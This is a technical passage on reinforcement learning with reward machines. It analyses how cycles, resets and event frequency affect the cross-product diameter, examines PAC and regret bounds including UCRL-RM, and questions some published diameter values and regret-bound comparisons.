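One can treat such a reset as an ordinary transition back to the starting pair. Suppose the corridor task ends after one round, and the next episode starts in (q_R, 1). Any action in (q_L, 1) now leads to (q_R, 1), whereas in the endless patrol the agent could move directly to (q_R, 2). The system is communicating again, and its diameter is 11 steps instead of 10, the length of the longest trip, from (q_L, 6) to (q_R, 6).

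Resets have limits, however:

- They must restore both parts of the system. If only the machine returns to its initial state, a broken decoration stays broken. If only the environment does, the machine stays in its failure state.
- They do not make unreachable pairs reachable, so the impossible three-state task above stays impossible.
- They can come too early. In the corridor, an agent that starts in (q_R, 1) earns its first reward on step 11, so it will never see a reward if episodes last only 10 steps.

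A robot that works without supervision may also have nobody to reset it, in which case the infinite diameter describes its situation correctly.

### Goals with no time limit

Resets also do not remove a limit on learning certain temporal-logic goals. The formula G ¬d, "never step on a decoration", is about the whole infinite future. A learner with such a goal tries to maximize the probability of satisfying the formula. Ideally, it would have a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ it finds a policy within ε of the best one. The number of samples required must depend only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions.

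Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that this is possible for an LTL formula only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the agent has satisfied it. "Visit A, B, C and D in that order within 100 steps" meets this condition, but the same goal without the deadline does not. G ¬d also fails it, because an agent that has avoided decorations for a million steps may still step on one later.

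The proof uses two processes that a learner cannot easily tell apart. In both, the agent starts in state g and has two actions. In the first process, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p, action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. In the second process, the two actions swap effects. An agent that always picks the correct action eventually reaches the goal, however small p is, so the best policy succeeds with probability 1.

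Until the agent has left g at least once, the two processes look the same and the learner can only guess. After N samples, this is still the situation with probability at least (1 − p)^N, and in at least one of the two processes the guess is then wrong at least half the time. The probability of error must not exceed δ, so ½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, which gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, the learner needs at least 16 samples if p = 0.1, 161 if p = 0.01 and 1,609 if p = 0.001. Every case has three states and two actions, so no formula based on those numbers alone can give a sufficient sample size. The result holds even if the agent can reset at any time. Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on this example, and the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

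At about the same time, *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proved a similar result for safety goals, which require the agent to always avoid something, and for goals that require it to eventually reach something.

Long-run average reward has the same difficulty, according to *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023). In the paper's example, the agent should stay in its initial state forever, and one of its two actions leaves that state with a small probability p. The learner has to see the agent leave before it can tell the actions apart.

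This does not contradict the regret bound for UCRL2, because that bound includes the diameter. Suppose a reset in the example from Yang and colleagues counts as an action that takes one step. The trip from the dead end to the goal then takes 1 + 1/p steps on average, or 1,001 steps if p = 0.001. The diameter therefore grows as the transition becomes rarer, even though the numbers of states and actions stay the same.

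### Discounting and recurrence time

One way to get a guarantee is to change the goal. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) showed that reward machines with discounted rewards are PAC-learnable. Discounting makes the distant future nearly irrelevant, so the learner can treat the task as having a fixed length. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps changes the total by at most 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the same is true after 917 steps. The theorem guarantees only that a finite number of samples is enough, and this number may be very large.

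But the best policy for the discounted task may not be the best one for the original goal. Suppose one route always reaches the goal in 100 steps, while another takes one step and is equally likely to end at the goal or at a dead end. If the aim is to reach the goal eventually, the long route is better. But with a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.99, the long route is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 and the short one 0.5 × 0.99 ≈ 0.50, so the agent takes the short one. A larger γ would fix this case, but the same problem would occur with a long enough safe route. Alur and colleagues proved that no general method can translate every LTL formula into a discounted reward machine whose optimal policies are also optimal for the formula under any transition probabilities.

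Perez and colleagues keep the original goal and instead add a number that describes the environment, the *ε-recurrence time*. Under a fixed policy, the agent eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and in which it keeps returning to every state. The recurrence time T is the number of steps the agent needs to visit every state in such a set twice with probability at least 1 − ε. By then, its behaviour shows what it will do forever. For a decision process, T is the largest such time over all policies that choose actions based only on the current state.

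Their algorithm, ω-PAC, works on the combined system of environment and automaton:

1. It assumes that any action it has tried fewer than k times in a state leads to certain success.
2. It computes the best policy under this assumption, follows it for T steps from the start and updates its estimates.
3. It stops when it has k samples of every action in every state that the policy can reach within T steps.

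The number of samples grows at most in proportion to S³AT³/ε⁴, apart from logarithms, where S counts the states of the combined system.

The recurrence time depends on the slowest policy, while the diameter assumes the fastest policy for each trip. Unlike the diameter, the recurrence time stays finite when there are traps, because remaining in a trap forever is also recurrent behaviour. Perez and colleagues tested ω-PAC on a small grid with a trap, where the agent had to keep visiting two particular cells. The combined system had 12 states and four actions, and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula gives a k of about 71 million. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy it returned was optimal. Perez and colleagues suspect a much smaller k would be enough in practice.

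A more serious difficulty is that the user has to give the algorithm T in advance. An overestimate is safe, but doubling T multiplies the bound on the number of samples by eight. For users who know only the smallest transition probability, Perez and colleagues provide a formula for an upper limit on T, but this limit can be extremely loose. For their grid, where the smallest probability is 0.2, the formula gives about 22 billion steps, while the actual value of T is 19 steps.

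## How cycles, resets and frequent events change the diameter

The number of machine states is a poor predictor of the cross-product diameter D×. A cycle of 100 machine states can make D× 51 times the environment's diameter, while a chain of 11 can make it more than 1,000 times that diameter. D× depends more on the direction of the transitions between machine states and on how much control the agent has over the events.

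### One-way cycles

In the four-corner patrol, the machine can only move forward, from q_A to q_B, q_C, q_D and back to q_A. Suppose the robot patrols an open 5 × 5 grid on which every move succeeds, with corners A, B, C and D in order around the edge. Neighbouring corners are 4 steps apart and opposite corners are 8 steps apart. The grid's diameter is therefore 8, but the cross-product diameter is 24.

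The longest trip starts at corner D with B next, and ends at corner B with A next. It has three parts:

1. First leg: the robot walks from D to B, which takes 8 steps.
2. Required legs: it walks from B to C and from C to D, which takes 4 steps each. Acting in B, C and D moves the machine to q_C, q_D and q_A.
3. Last leg: it walks from D back to B, which takes 8 steps. It has to keep away from A, because acting there would move the machine on to q_B.

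Triggering an event costs no extra time, because the same action also takes the robot one step towards its next corner.

To check that no trip is longer, one can sort the trips by how often the machine changes state:

| Machine transitions | Legs of the longest trip | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 + 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 + 4 + 8 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 + 4 + 4 + 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 0 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 8 | 20 |

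A trip needs four transitions only if the robot starts in the corner that comes next. For example, if the robot is in corner A and the machine is in q_A, the first leg has length zero, and any action moves the machine to q_B. The robot therefore has to complete a lap to reach any other position with the machine in q_A.

The diameter grows linearly with the length of the cycle. For a machine with Q states that counts several laps around the same grid, the longest trip takes 8 + 4(Q − 2) + 8 = 4Q + 8 steps. The machine that rewards only every tenth lap has 40 states, so its D× is 168, although the grid has a diameter of 8.

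There is also a rough ceiling that needs no detailed count. A trip through a one-way cycle has at most Q legs. If the agent can get from any cell to any other within D steps without triggering an unwanted event, each leg takes at most D steps and

D× ≤ Q·D.

This gives an upper bound of 32 for the four-corner patrol and 320 for the version with 40 states. Both true values are lower because the required legs join neighbouring corners. For the corridor patrol, the true value equals the bound, 2 × 5 = 10.

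Bourel and colleagues give a similar rule for machines in general. When events are scarce, as they expect in practice, D× ≤ D·N, where N is the longest path within the machine. N has to count the machine states on the path, not the arrows. The corridor patrol has only one arrow from q_R to q_L, so counting arrows would give N = 1, and the rule would put D× at 5 instead of 10.

D× also depends on where events happen. If the robot has to visit the corners in the order A, C, B, D, the machine keeps the same shape and only the labels on its arrows change. But two of the four legs in each lap now run diagonally across the grid, so a lap takes 24 steps instead of 16, and D× rises from 24 to 28.

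Unreliable moves make every leg of the task take longer. If each move fails half the time, the grid's diameter doubles to 16, as it did in the corridor, and D× doubles to 48.

### Two-way cycles

If the machine can also move backwards, the agent can take the shorter way round. Bourel and colleagues illustrate this with an environment of two states, o₀ and o₁. Their calculation implies that each step leads to o₁ with probability p, which is below 1/2, and otherwise to o₀, whatever the agent does. In o₀ there is one action and no event. In o₁ there are two actions, one triggering an event that moves the machine one state clockwise and the other an event that moves it one state counter-clockwise.

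The environment's diameter is 1/p, the average time from o₀ to o₁. To find D×, suppose the agent starts in o₀ and wants to end in o₁, with the machine n states further round the cycle. It needs n visits to o₁ to move the machine and one more visit to finish. Each visit takes 1/p steps on average, so the trip takes (n + 1)/p steps. The farthest machine state is ⌊Q/2⌋ arrows away, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For p below 1/3, this is the longest trip, and

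D× = (⌊Q/2⌋ + 1)/p.

With p = 0.1 and Q = 20, D× is 110, compared with 10 for the environment alone. For large Q, D× grows as Q/(2p).

If both actions in o₁ instead move the machine clockwise, D× rises to about 212, so the backward arrows nearly halve D×. The value is slightly above the ceiling Q·D = 200 because the agent cannot avoid the events. When the target is o₀ with the machine in a particular state, the agent has a 0.1 probability of landing in o₁ instead. Its next action then moves the machine past that state, and it has to go all the way round again.

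The formula that Bourel and colleagues published for the two-way cycle is slightly different:

D× = ⌊Q/2⌋/p + 1 + p/(1 − p).

For p = 0.1 and Q = 20 this gives 101.1 instead of 110. Their derivation is based on trips that end in o₀ and lets the agent wait in o₁ without triggering an event. But they describe both actions in o₁ as triggering one, and Bourel and colleagues kept the same formula in 2024, when they made labels depend only on the environment state and the action. Even if the agent could wait, a trip that ends in o₁ would still take (⌊Q/2⌋ + 1)/p steps. The correction adds less than 1/p whatever the size of the machine, so D× still grows in proportion to Q/p.

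### The restricted diameter

An agent can't reach most machine states with its next action. In a two-way cycle of 100 states, for example, one event can lead to only two of them. Bourel and colleagues therefore define a second diameter that accounts for this.

For a combined state s = (q, o), let B(s) be the set of machine states that can follow directly:

B(s) = { q′ : τ(q′ | q, L(o, a)) > 0 for some action a }.

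The restricted diameter of s is the longest of the fastest trips between pairs whose machine states belong to this set:

D_s = max over s₁ ≠ s₂ in B(s) × 𝒪 of [ min over policies π of E[ T(s₂ | π, s₁) ] ],

where 𝒪 is the set of environment states. The restriction applies only to the two ends of a trip. On the way, the machine can pass through any state. Since B(s) is part of the full set of machine states, D_s is never larger than D×.

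A learner that knows the reward machine can be unsure only about which of these pairs comes next, so some regret bounds can replace much of their dependence on D× with D_s.

In the two-way cycle, there are two cases:

- In (q, o₀) no event can occur, so B(s) contains only q. The longest trip is from (q, o₁) to (q, o₀). Any action in o₁ moves the machine away from q, and the agent has to bring it back. This takes 1/p + 2/(1 − p) steps on average, or 12.2 for p = 0.1.
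- In (q, o₁) the machine moves to one of its two neighbours. These are two arrows apart if Q is at least 4, so the longest trip takes (2 + 1)/p steps, or 30 for p = 0.1.

The published values are 1/p = 10 for o₀ and 2/p + 1 + p/(1 − p) = 21.1 for o₁. They differ from the corrected ones for the same reasons as before. For p = 0.1, the two sets of values compare as follows:

| Machine states Q | D×, published | D×, corrected | Largest D_s, published | Largest D_s, corrected |
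|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.1 | 30 | 21.1 | 30 |
| 10 | 51.1 | 60 | 21.1 | 30 |
| 20 | 101.1 | 110 | 21.1 | 30 |
| 100 | 501.1 | 510 | 21.1 | 30 |

In both versions D× grows with Q while the restricted diameter stays the same, at a small multiple of 1/p.

The reduction is much smaller for one-way cycles. In the four-corner patrol, B(s) always contains a single machine state, but the restricted diameter is still 20, compared with a D× of 24. A robot in corner A with A next needs 20 steps to get to corner B with A next, because it has to visit every other corner first. In the corridor patrol, the restricted diameter is 9, compared with a D× of 10. A small B(s) helps only if the agent can move quickly between the relevant pairs, which depends on the rest of the machine and on the environment. Bourel and colleagues prove their lower bound with a machine made of two one-way cycles, whose largest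 restricted diameters are close to D×.

A machine that combines several sub-tasks falls between these extremes. Bourel and colleagues computed an example with six event locations around a central location. Where the agent goes from the centre is random, and at each event location it chooses whether to trigger the event. The machine has a start state and six sub-tasks, five with three states each and one with N states. Their figures imply that D× rises by 65%, from about 103 to about 170, as N rises from 4 to 12. A combined measure of the restricted diameters rises by only 28%, and hardly changes between N = 4 and N = 6.

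### Chains with resets

Some tasks require several correct events in a row, and any wrong event sends the machine back to its initial state. The diameter can then be very large, even in a small environment.

Suppose an environment has two cells, and each step takes the agent to either cell with probability 0.5, whatever the agent does. Acting in one cell triggers the right event, and acting in the other triggers the wrong one. The environment's diameter is 2. The reward machine has 11 states in a chain, and the agent needs ten right events in a row to get from the first state to the last.

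Let p be the probability of a right event and e(k) the expected number of steps to get k right events in a row. After k − 1 of them, the agent takes one more step. With probability 1 − p, this step triggers the wrong event and the agent has to start again. So

e(k) = e(k−1) + 1 + (1 − p)·e(k), which gives e(k) = (e(k−1) + 1)/p.

For p = 0.5, the values are 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on, roughly doubling each time. In general, for a chain of L events,

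e(L) = (p^(−L) − 1)/(1 − p).

For L = 10 this is 2,046 steps, and D× is at least as large.

The growth is exponential because every failure erases all progress. An attempt succeeds with probability p^L, so the agent needs about 1/p^L attempts. No policy is faster than any other, because the agent cannot influence the events.

Other responses to a wrong event are much cheaper. The next table gives the expected number of steps to reach the end of the chain for p = 0.5:

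| Effect of a wrong event | L = 5 | L = 10 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Machine moves back one state | 30 | 110 | 420 |
| Machine returns to its initial state | 62 | 2,046 | 2,097,150 |

With no effect, the time grows in proportion to L. With one step back, it grows roughly as L².

Bourel and colleagues' two-state environment with rare events is a chain of this kind. The right event has probability p at best, the environment's diameter is 1/(1 − p), and D× is greater than 1/p^L for a chain of L events. With p = 0.1 and five events, the environment's diameter is about 1.1 and D× is more than 100,000. Bourel and colleagues attribute the difficulty to "dense" events, which occur at nearly every step.

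Frequent events alone do not make the diameter large, however. In a variant with the same two cells and the same chain of ten events, the agent can choose between the right and the wrong event in one cell, and no event occurs in the other. An agent that always chooses the right event is never reset, and it reaches the end of the chain in 20 steps on average instead of 2,046. The machine and the movement between cells are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the agent's control over the events.

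Resets are also harmless if the agent can easily walk around the places that trigger them. Suppose acting in a wrong corner in the four-corner patrol returns the machine to q_A. With reliable moves, D× is still 24, because a robot that needs to go from C to A without triggering B or D can cross the middle of the grid. Some trips become shorter, because a robot that needs the machine in q_A can visit a wrong corner on purpose.

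### How often is too often?

Between full control and none, the result depends on how often resets occur compared with the length of the task. Suppose an alarm goes off at random with probability r at each step, and every alarm returns the patrol machine to its initial state. One lap takes 16 steps and ten laps take 160. The formula for e(L) applies with p = 1 − r and L equal to the number of steps, if one ignores the walk back to corner A after an alarm:

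| Alarm probability per step | One lap (16 steps) | Ten laps (160 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 160 |
| 0.01 | 17.4 | 399 |
| 0.1 | 44 | about 210 million |

The slowdown depends mainly on r times the length of the task, which is the average number of alarms in that many steps. When this average is 0.16, alarms add 9% to the time. At 1.6 they multiply the time by 2.5, and at 16 by about 1.3 million. Rare resets can therefore make a long task very slow even if they hardly affect a short one.

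An agent does not always have to make the longest trip, even when the diameter is large. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) notes that a diameter can be large simply because some states are hard to reach. Suppose a designer takes an otherwise easy task and adds a small bonus for ten right events in a row. D× then exceeds 2,000 in the two-cell environment, even if the bonus is so small that an agent could ignore it and still earn nearly the maximum reward.

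### Resets that the agent can choose

Resets can also shorten trips if the agent decides when to use them. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez et al., 2025) uses such resets to make the diameter finite in systems where it would otherwise be infinite.

In their example, the agent should stay forever either in states where a is true or in states where it is false. The automaton for this task has a separate accepting state for each option, with no path between the two states. The combined system is therefore not communicating, even if the agent can move freely through the environment.

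Kazemi and colleagues add an action that returns the machine to its initial state and leaves the environment unchanged. The agent can then get from any pair to any other that is reachable from the start:

1. It walks to the environment's initial state, which takes at most D steps on average, whatever the machine does in the meantime.
2. It resets the machine, which takes one step.
3. It travels from the initial pair to its target.

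The diameter is therefore at most D + 1 plus the longest trip from the initial pair. In the trap example, this replaces an infinite diameter with a finite one.

If there is no trap, a reset action may not reduce the diameter at all. In the four-corner patrol, a reset would cut the trip from corner D with B next to corner B with A next from 24 steps to 9. But the trip from corner C with A next to corner A with D next also takes 24 steps, and a reset cannot shorten it because it already starts in q_A, so D× stays at 24.

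A reset action also needs a penalty, or the agent might collect the same reward repeatedly by resetting. Kazemi and colleagues show that a large enough penalty prevents this. In their construction, each accepting transition earns 1. Suppose every policy that never stops resetting does so at least once in 50 steps on average. A penalty of more than 50 per reset then gives all such policies a negative average reward, while a policy that stops resetting earns at least zero.

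Kazemi and colleagues' method covers only goals that no finite history can rule out. "Eventually stay in a" is such a goal, because an agent that has left a many times can still settle there. The method excludes "never step on a decoration" because resetting the machine does not undo a step already taken. It learned optimal policies in continuing tasks where earlier methods had failed because the combined system was not communicating.

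### What the drawing shows

Part of this analysis needs only a drawing of the machine, on which a reader can count the arrows on the shortest path between each pair of machine states. Every arrow takes at least one action, so if all combined states are reachable, D× is at least the length of the longest of these shortest paths. That length is Q − 1 arrows in a one-way cycle and ⌊Q/2⌋ in a two-way cycle. The drawing also shows which machine states have no way out, and whether a wrong event does nothing, moves the machine back a little or returns it to the start. The arrows that leave a state limit the size of B(s).

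If the agent cannot see the machine state, another visible property matters, namely whether the machine has merging events. An event merges two machine states if it sends both to the same next state, as event A does with q_A and q_B in the patrol machine. The two-way cycle has no such event. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained agents on 103 machines without merging events. In 86 cases, the trained network did not represent the hidden machine state well enough to pass the paper's test.

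The lengths of the legs depend on the environment. The same four-state cycle gives a D× of 24 or 28 on the same grid, depending on the order of the corners. The drawing also cannot show whether a sequence of events is physically impossible, as in the corridor task that requires the right end directly after the left end. It does not show whether the agent can avoid or choose the events either, which in the ten-event chain is the difference between 20 steps and 2,046.

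For long chains with resets, a rough idea of the environment is not enough to predict the expected time. With 20 events in a row, the expected time is 72 steps if each event succeeds with probability 0.9 and 429 steps if the probability is 0.8. A designer estimating this probability from a few trials could easily be off by 0.1.

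## From diameter to the amount of experience needed

A designer who knows D× can get a first estimate of the experience needed by applying the UCRL2 bound to the combined system. With S = QO states, the bound is of order D×·QO·√(AT). For the corridor patrol, this is 10 · 12 · √(2T) ≈ 170√T.

This estimate is higher than necessary because UCRL2 treats every pair of machine state and environment state as a separate place. In the ten-lap patrol with 40 machine states, it would learn what "left" does in each cell 40 times, even though the move has the same effect in every machine state. Bourel and colleagues designed the UCRL-RM algorithm to use this fact, and proved what were, to their knowledge, the first regret bounds for reward machines with long-run average reward.

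### How UCRL-RM works

The designer gives the algorithm the reward machine, including its rewards, and the labelling function. The algorithm has to learn only the environment's transition probabilities p(o′ | o, a). The combined system must be communicating. UCRL-RM then follows the same plan as UCRL2, with changes in most steps:

1. For every environment state o and action a, it counts the visits so far, N, and records which environment states followed. It pools visits from all machine states.
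2. It draws a confidence set around the observed frequencies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probabilities always lie within √((2/N)·(1 + 1/N)·log(√(N+1)·(2^O − 2)·OA/δ)) of them, where the distance is again the sum of absolute differences.
3. It computes an optimistic policy for the combined system by value iteration. For each pair (q, o) and each action, it looks up the next machine state in the machine's table and chooses the most favourable probabilities that the confidence set allows.
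4. The agent follows this policy until the count for some (o, a) has doubled, and then the algorithm plans again.

In the third step, the favourable probabilities can differ between machine states. In the corridor patrol, the algorithm may assume that "right" works unusually well while the machine is in q_R and unusually badly while it is in q_L. In a real corridor, the probabilities don't depend on the machine state, but letting them differ keeps the calculation simple, and the plan is still optimistic.

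Pooling reduces the number of things to learn from QOA to OA, or from 4,000 to 100 for the ten-lap patrol on the 5 × 5 grid. The agent also changes its policy less often, at most about 1,600 times in a million steps, compared with at most about 44,000 for UCRL2.

The confidence sets are also much tighter than those in the original UCRL2. In the corridor patrol with δ = 0.05, a set begins to exclude something after 7 visits, and there are 12 combinations to visit. If UCRL2 uses the same kind of set on the combined system, it needs 9 visits to each of 24 combinations.

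This version is called UCRL-RM-L1. A second version, UCRL-RM-B, uses Bernstein's inequality to compute a separate interval for each transition probability. These intervals are narrow for probabilities close to 0 or 1.

### The regret bound

Bourel and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the regret of UCRL-RM-L1 is at most of order

√(c_M·A·T·(O + log T)) + D×·√(T·log T),

where

c_M = Σ over environment states o of [ max over machine states q of D²_(q,o) ].

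Here D_(q,o) is the restricted diameter of the pair (q, o). In the corridor patrol it is 9 for every pair, so c_M = 6 · 81 = 486.

The restricted diameter enters the first term in four steps:

1. Suppose the agent acts in the pair s = (q, o). Because the algorithm knows the machine, it is unsure only which of the pairs with a machine state in B(s) comes next.
2. An error in the transition probabilities matters only if the possible next pairs differ in value. If they were all worth the same, the agent would lose nothing by confusing them.
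3. Their values differ by at most D_s, for the same reason that values in the UCRL2 analysis differ by at most D.
4. After N visits, the error in the probabilities is of order √((O + log T)/N). Since N pools the visits from all machine states, the proof uses the largest restricted diameter for each environment state. Adding up the losses over all OA combinations gives the first term.

The second term comes mainly from bad luck. Even with perfect knowledge, an agent sometimes lands in a worse pair than it expected, and the proof allows a loss of up to D× each time. This allowance looks larger than necessary. The next pair always has a machine state in B(s), so the restricted diameter should limit this loss too. D× would then appear only in a term that grows with log T. The published bounds, including the version Bourel and colleagues restated in 2024, still contain D×·√(T·log T).

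The bound for UCRL-RM-B replaces the factor O with the number of environment states that can follow each action, which is 1 if every move succeeds. In the corridor patrol, this reduces the coefficient of √T in the first term from about 76 to about 31, ignoring logarithms.

### How large is the saving?

With the same improved confidence sets, UCRL2 has a regret bound of order D×·√(QOAT·(QO + log T)) on the combined system. Bourel and colleagues compare this with their bound for UCRL-RM. When T is moderate, so that O is larger than log T, their bound is smaller by a factor of at least Q, and by up to Q² if the restricted diameters are as small as D×/Q. For very long runs, it is smaller by a factor of at least √Q, and by up to Q^(3/2) if the restricted diameters are that small.

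These comparisons leave out the term D×·√(T·log T). Suppose the restricted diameters do equal D×/Q. Without logarithms, the two bounds are then

- UCRL2: D×·√T · QO√A
- UCRL-RM: D×·√T · (O√A/Q + 1)

When Q is much smaller than O√A, the "+ 1" hardly matters and the ratio is close to Q². Once Q is larger than O√A, the "+ 1" dominates and the ratio grows only in proportion to Q.

Bourel and colleagues illustrate the largest savings with the two-way cycle in a two-state environment. There, O = 2 and A = 2, so O√A is only 2.8. Even a machine with four states is past this point. The "moderate" case does not arise either, because log T exceeds 2 after eight steps. The next table uses the corrected diameters for p = 0.1 and a run of a million steps, and leaves out constant factors:

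| Machine states Q | Q² | Saving without the D× term | Saving with both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 12 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 400 | 40 | 12 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 819 | 72 |

The constants in the proof are about 4.8 for the first term and 0.7 for the second, so the second term becomes larger than the first later than the table suggests. With Q = 100 and δ = 0.05, the second term is larger even with these constants.

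A factor of 72 is still a large saving. The factor of Q is also safer than the factor of Q² because it comes from pooling the counts and does not require small restricted diameters.

### A task that no algorithm can learn quickly

Bourel and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For suitable sizes, there is a task on which every algorithm has an expected regret of at least a constant times

√(D×·O·A·T),

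even if it knows the reward machine. They could not simply insert S = QO into the lower bound of Jaksch and colleagues. The worst-case process behind that bound cannot arise from combining an environment with a reward machine, so they had to design a hard environment and a hard machine together.

The environment is a tree with two extra states, o_A and o_B. The agent starts at the root, walks to a leaf and picks an action there, so it has roughly OA combinations of leaf and action to choose from. It then lands in o_A or o_B with equal probability, except that one combination leads to o_A slightly more often. The agent stays where it landed for D×/(6Q) steps on average, then returns to the root.

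The machine consists of two cycles of about Q/2 states each, which share a starting state. From the starting state, the machine enters the rewarding cycle if the agent leaves o_A and the other cycle if the agent leaves o_B. After that, the machine moves one step along its cycle each time the agent leaves o_A or o_B. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in o_A or o_B while the machine is in the rewarding cycle, and no reward while it is in the other cycle.

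A single choice therefore decides the reward for the whole next lap. With Q = 21 and D× = 2,100, for example, a lap of the rewarding cycle takes 11 trips to o_A or o_B, with an average stay of about 17 steps each, but only the choice before the first trip matters. The agent must find the one good choice among roughly OA, and it can test a choice only T/D× times, up to a constant factor. By standard results for multi-armed bandits, it loses the equivalent of about √(OA·T/D×) laps. Each lap is worth an amount proportional to D×, so the total loss is on the order of √(D×·OAT).

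The restricted diameters in this task are close to D×, so the upper bound for UCRL-RM-L1 is at least of order D×·√(OAT). The two bounds therefore differ by at least a factor of √D×. If O is larger than log T, the factor grows to about √(D×·O), which is 50 for D× = 100 and O = 25, although Bourel and colleagues call their regret "near-optimal".

### Where Q is hidden

Bourel and colleagues describe their upper bounds as independent of Q, whereas earlier bounds contain √Q. Q does not appear explicitly in their formula, but the diameters in it usually depend on Q.

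For example, in the patrol that counts laps on the 5 × 5 grid, the restricted diameter with Q machine states is 4Q + 4, and c_M is 25 times the square of that diameter. Going from 4 machine states to 40 raises the term √(c_M·A·O) in UCRL-RM's bound from 1,000 to 8,200, and the corresponding term for UCRL2 from 4,800 to 336,000. The longer cycle therefore makes UCRL-RM's bound about 8 times larger, compared with 70 times for UCRL2.

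The lower bound contains Q in the same way. It applies only if D× is at least Q·(6 + 2·log_A O), which is about 10.6·Q for 25 cells and four actions. So √(D×·OAT) grows at least as fast as √Q in the tasks the bound covers.

The bounds are independent of Q only if adding machine states leaves the distances unchanged. In the two-way cycle, D× changes as Q grows, even though c_M stays the same.

### From regret to a number of steps

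Suppose the regret after T steps is at most C·√T. The average loss per step is then at most C/√T, which falls below ε once

T ≥ C²/ε².

Apart from constants and logarithms, this gives the following requirements:

| Algorithm | Steps needed | Corridor patrol, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 on the combined system | (D×·QO·√A)²/ε² | 288 million |
| UCRL-RM-L1 | (√(c_M·A·O) + D×)²/ε² | 75 million |

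The best policy for the corridor patrol earns 0.1 per step, so ε = 0.01 means losing a tenth of that reward. The number of steps needed grows with the square of the regret, so an algorithm with half the regret needs a quarter of the steps. Doubling all the distances quadruples the number of steps in the upper bounds, but only doubles it in the lower bound, which grows as D×·OA/ε².

As with the 2010 bounds, these numbers are useful mainly for comparing tasks. They describe the average reward during learning, including the reward lost to every experiment. They do not guarantee that the learner can identify one good policy at the end. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*, point out that no general method turns a regret bound for average reward into such a guarantee.

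### The published bound terms

Bourel and colleagues calculated the main term of each bound for two families of tasks, without constants, logarithms or the factor √T. One is RiverSwim with a patrol between its two ends. The other is the machine with six sub-tasks, one of which has N states:

| Task | UCRL-RM-L1 | UCRL-RM-B | UCRL2B | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, O = 6 | 93.8 | 54.0 | 133.6 | 334.3 |
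| RiverSwim, O = 20 | 726.0 | 229.6 | 1,009.4 | 4,542.5 |
| RiverSwim, O = 100 | 8,595.8 | 1,215.6 | 12,044.3 | 120,745.6 |
| Six sub-tasks, N = 4 | 468.0 | 272.4 | 3,032.0 | 20,339.3 |
| Six sub-tasks, N = 12 | 600.2 | 348.3 | 5,932.8 | 47,090.0 |

UCRL2B is a version of UCRL2 with Bernstein intervals. According to the table, knowing the machine improves the bound by a factor of 3.6 in the smallest RiverSwim and by a factor of 78 in the largest task with six sub-tasks.

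The columns for UCRL-RM leave out the D× term. Adding it raises 93.8 to about 114 and 600.2 to about 770, before logarithms, so it does not change the overall comparison much.

More seriously, the RiverSwim values for UCRL-RM do not fit the definition of the restricted diameter. The definition covers trips between any two cells, so D_s cannot be smaller than the diameter of RiverSwim, which is 14.72 for six cells. The entry for UCRL-RM-L1 should therefore be at least √(12 · 6 · 14.72²) ≈ 125, not 93.8. A direct calculation gives restricted diameters of 16.4 for the first cell and 18.7 for the other five, and an entry of about 156. The improvement over UCRL2 is then a factor of 2.1, close to Q = 2. For 100 cells, the entry should be at least 46,000, so the improvement is at most a factor of 2.6, while the published values imply 14.

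Bourel and colleagues used the same procedure for the task with six sub-tasks, so the factor of 78 is uncertain too. UCRL-RM should still have a clear advantage there, because with N = 12 the machine has 28 states, and pooling alone improves the main term by a factor of 28.

### Experiments

Bourel and colleagues compared both versions of UCRL-RM with three algorithms that ran on the combined system without using its structure. Two of these, UCRL2 and UCRL2B, used the improved confidence sets. The third, TSDE, repeatedly draws a plausible MDP at random and follows the best policy for it. They gave the rewards to every algorithm except TSDE, which had to learn them because it behaved erratically when given them.

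| Environment | Task | Steps | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 6 cells | patrol both ends | 100,000 | 200 |
| Grid with 2 rooms | patrol 3 corners | 500,000 | 100 |
| Grid with 4 rooms | patrol 4 corners | 1,000,000 | 100 |

In all three environments, both versions of UCRL-RM had much lower regret than the other algorithms. In the six-cell RiverSwim, the other algorithms showed no significant learning within 100,000 steps, while the average reward of UCRL-RM-L1 quickly approached the optimum. The formula for UCRL-RM-L1 gives an upper bound of about a billion steps to get within a tenth of the optimum in this task, which is several orders of magnitude too high.

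In the two grids, UCRL-RM-L1 did better than UCRL-RM-B, although UCRL-RM-B has the smaller bound. One reason is that value iteration converged poorly with Bernstein intervals, so Bourel and colleagues limited computing time by stopping it after 100 rounds in every environment except the six-cell RiverSwim. UCRL-RM-B and UCRL2B both did worse as a result, since they acted on unfinished plans.

The effect was greatest in an additional test on a 20-cell RiverSwim with 500,000 steps. Both Bernstein algorithms did poorly, and UCRL2B collected hardly any reward until near the end. UCRL-RM-L1 again approached the optimum fastest. These results are therefore weak evidence about which kind of confidence set is better when the planner has enough time.

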